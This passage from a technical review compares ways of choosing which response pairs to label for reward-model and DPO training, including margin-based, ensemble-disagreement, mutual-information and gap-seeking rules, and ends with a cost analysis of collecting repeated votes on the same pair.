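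Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeller. One model completed IMDB film reviews, and the other wrote TL;DR summaries. They collected 128 labels per round and averaged the results over nine runs. They also tested choosing prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, which measures how varied the responses are rather than the model's uncertainty about a preference. The win rates have standard errors of about 1 point.

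| Task and number of labels | Random | High-entropy prompts | Largest margins | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting the pairs with the largest margins beat random selection in all four rows, and the model had ranked many of those pairs confidently but wrongly. However, Muldrew and colleagues did not test the smallest margins. They also restarted training from the original model after each round of labelling, which reset every implicit margin to zero. A pair whose label contradicted the earlier model's ranking would therefore get a large weight only if the new model learned the same mistake.

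Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the models' different starting points. Muldrew and colleagues began without any preference training and bought only a few hundred labels, so their model's confidence may have been a poor guide. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because training on large-margin pairs gave Yang and colleagues their worst results even though their model also ranked more than a third of those pairs wrongly.

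*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule on newer models. The paper calls this rule uncertainty-based because it first selects high-entropy prompts, but it then picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Each model generated new responses throughout DPO training, and both methods used the same number of labels. The table shows win rates on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three runs. The model named in each column supplied the labels and judged the results.

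| Model | Random, Skywork | Selected, Skywork | Random, GPT-5-mini | Selected, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The selection rule never beat random selection by as much as a point, and with GPT-5-mini it did worse for every model. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The rule did help prevent some failures. With Beaver, a reward model for safety, random selection lowered Gemma's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because training collapsed in some runs, while accuracy barely changed with the selection rule.

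Oh and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing the pairs with the largest implicit margins for labelling offers little benefit over random choice. It does not support their broader conclusion that active selection offers little benefit, because they did not test selecting pairs by small margins or by disagreement between models.

### Ensembles against random choice

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, an early test on human labels, Gleave and Irving (2022) also found no benefit from choosing pairs by model disagreement. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on TL;DR summaries with up to 4,096 labels, choosing each pair to label from 16 random candidates. Choosing the pair whose prediction was closest to 50% did no better than random selection, and neither did choosing the pair on which an ensemble's predictions varied most.

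Gleave and Irving suggest a different cause for each failure. The amount of label noise varied greatly between pairs, so the rule that favoured predictions near 50% may have mostly selected pairs whose labels were close to random. The ensemble should have avoided this, but its members all came from the same pre-trained language model and may have been too similar. In a test with known label probabilities, the correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36.

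*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same training data, scored the same responses differently. An ensemble can therefore be diverse even when its members share a starting point. But for this disagreement to help choose which pairs to label, it has to be largest where the models are wrong.

Redundancy is another problem. If the models disagree about multiplication, a rule that scores each pair separately may select a hundred multiplication pairs in one batch, when a few would resolve most of the disagreement. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) found that selecting pairs by mutual information alone did no better than random selection on TL;DR, and that only about 70% of the prompts in each batch selected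 this way were distinct.

They then added a term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled. The combined rule needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same quality on TL;DR, and 68% fewer on a test set of news summaries. The reduction on TL;DR was about the same when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model that the ensemble was built on with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted human preferences, but did not use it to train a language model.

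Of the eight rules Shen and colleagues tested, BatchBALD accounts for redundancy by calculating mutual information for a whole batch at once, but it still did worse than the D-optimal rule, which uses Fisher information. The D-optimal rule worked better with smaller batches than with larger ones, because the reward model could learn from each batch before the next was chosen.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports a clearer success with language models. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are split, the method requests a label for a pair of responses. Otherwise the ensemble supplies the label. The language model trains on both kinds of label with DPO, while the ensemble trains only on the requested ones.

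As a control, the researchers collected labels for the same share of prompts, chosen at random. On Llama 3.2 1B, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than random choice at every budget tested. On AlpacaEval 2, the method brought Qwen 2.5 1.5B to a length-controlled win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 labels, while Online DPO, which used a label for every prompt, reached 12.9% with 64,000. For Llama 3 8B, the method matched SEA, the closest earlier method, at 44.4% with a third fewer labels.

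Split votes still don't always distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If two responses are equally good, tiny differences in score can divide the votes evenly between them. *AERO* therefore excludes pairs when the average entropy of the models' predictions is high, which roughly means predictions between 29% and 71%. Removing this filter made little difference. But the labels came from a noise-free reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the filter would help with human raters, whose labels on such pairs are close to random.

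Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, show that the best choice of pairs also depends on what the labels will be used to train. They collected responses from 30 language models, had a language-model judge compare one pair per prompt, and used the labels to train both a reward model and a DPO model. The table shows gains over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

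| Rule | Pair it looks for | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two responses that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | One likely best and one likely worst response | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest gap that the uncertainty allows | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat score differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were about as useful as random ones for the reward model, but clearly worse for DPO. Selecting pairs with wide gaps worked best for both. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, two rules that do this, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs.

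Wide gaps may help partly because the chosen responses are better, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. But DTS also finds high-quality responses, and it still did worse than random selection because it often compares two strong answers, so good chosen responses were not enough without a gap. Yang and colleagues' pairs came from the model in training, while the pairs here came from 30 models of very different ability, which may explain part of the conflict between the results.

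The size of the labelling budget may matter too. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends choosing pairs by expected information when labels are scarce. It found that a different method, based on aggregate rankings, beat random pairs when the budget was practically unlimited.

### Paying for several votes on one pair

The developer can also use the next label on a pair that already has one, and can use mutual information to tell when this is worthwhile. Suppose half the models give a pair a positive margin and the other half give it a negative margin of the same size.

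| Margins under the models | Value of the first vote | Value of a second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0.72 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.044 bits | 0.041 bits |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the pair with margins of 3 and −3, the first vote resolves most of the uncertainty. On the near-tie with margins of 0.5 and −0.5, one vote resolves very little, so a second vote gives only slightly less information than a first vote on a new pair of the same kind. Collecting repeated votes on a near-tie is therefore better only when the remaining new pairs would each give less than about 0.04 bits, for example because the models already agree about them.

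Repeated votes can also make sense when new pairs are expensive to produce. Melo and colleagues cite agreement between labellers of 60% to 75%. If two raters agree 60% of the time and every pair is equally hard, each rater picks the better response about 72% of the time. The majority of three raters is then right 81% of the time. Early in DPO, the average push towards the better response is the share of correct labels minus one half:

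three new pairs with one vote each: 3 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.66

one pair with three votes: 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31

Collecting one vote on each of three new pairs gives about twice as much training signal as collecting three votes on one pair. Three votes on one pair give more signal per dollar only if producing a pair costs more than about four times as much as a vote. Short answers from a language model cost far less than that, though a long research report or a solution written by an expert might cost more.

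A majority label discards information in the individual votes. If six out of ten raters prefer one response, training on the share of votes works like label smoothing with ε = 0.4, except that ε is measured for each pair instead of fixed for all pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares majority and vote-share labels on four datasets with several votes per pair.

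A developer can also use a few votes to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without an ensemble. Three raters would agree unanimously on the arithmetic pair about 86% of the time, but only 25% on a true tie. After a split vote, the developer can stop buying labels for that pair. Continuing until the order is clear would take about 400 votes at a true margin of 0.2, which would cost $40 to $280 at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

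These calculations assume that the votes are independent. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 for about 60%. Repeated votes would average out some of GPT-3.5's inconsistency, but a second vote from GPT-4 would add little. If a judge consistently favours longer answers, asking it again will usually produce the same mistake, so the developer would need votes from different judges or from people.
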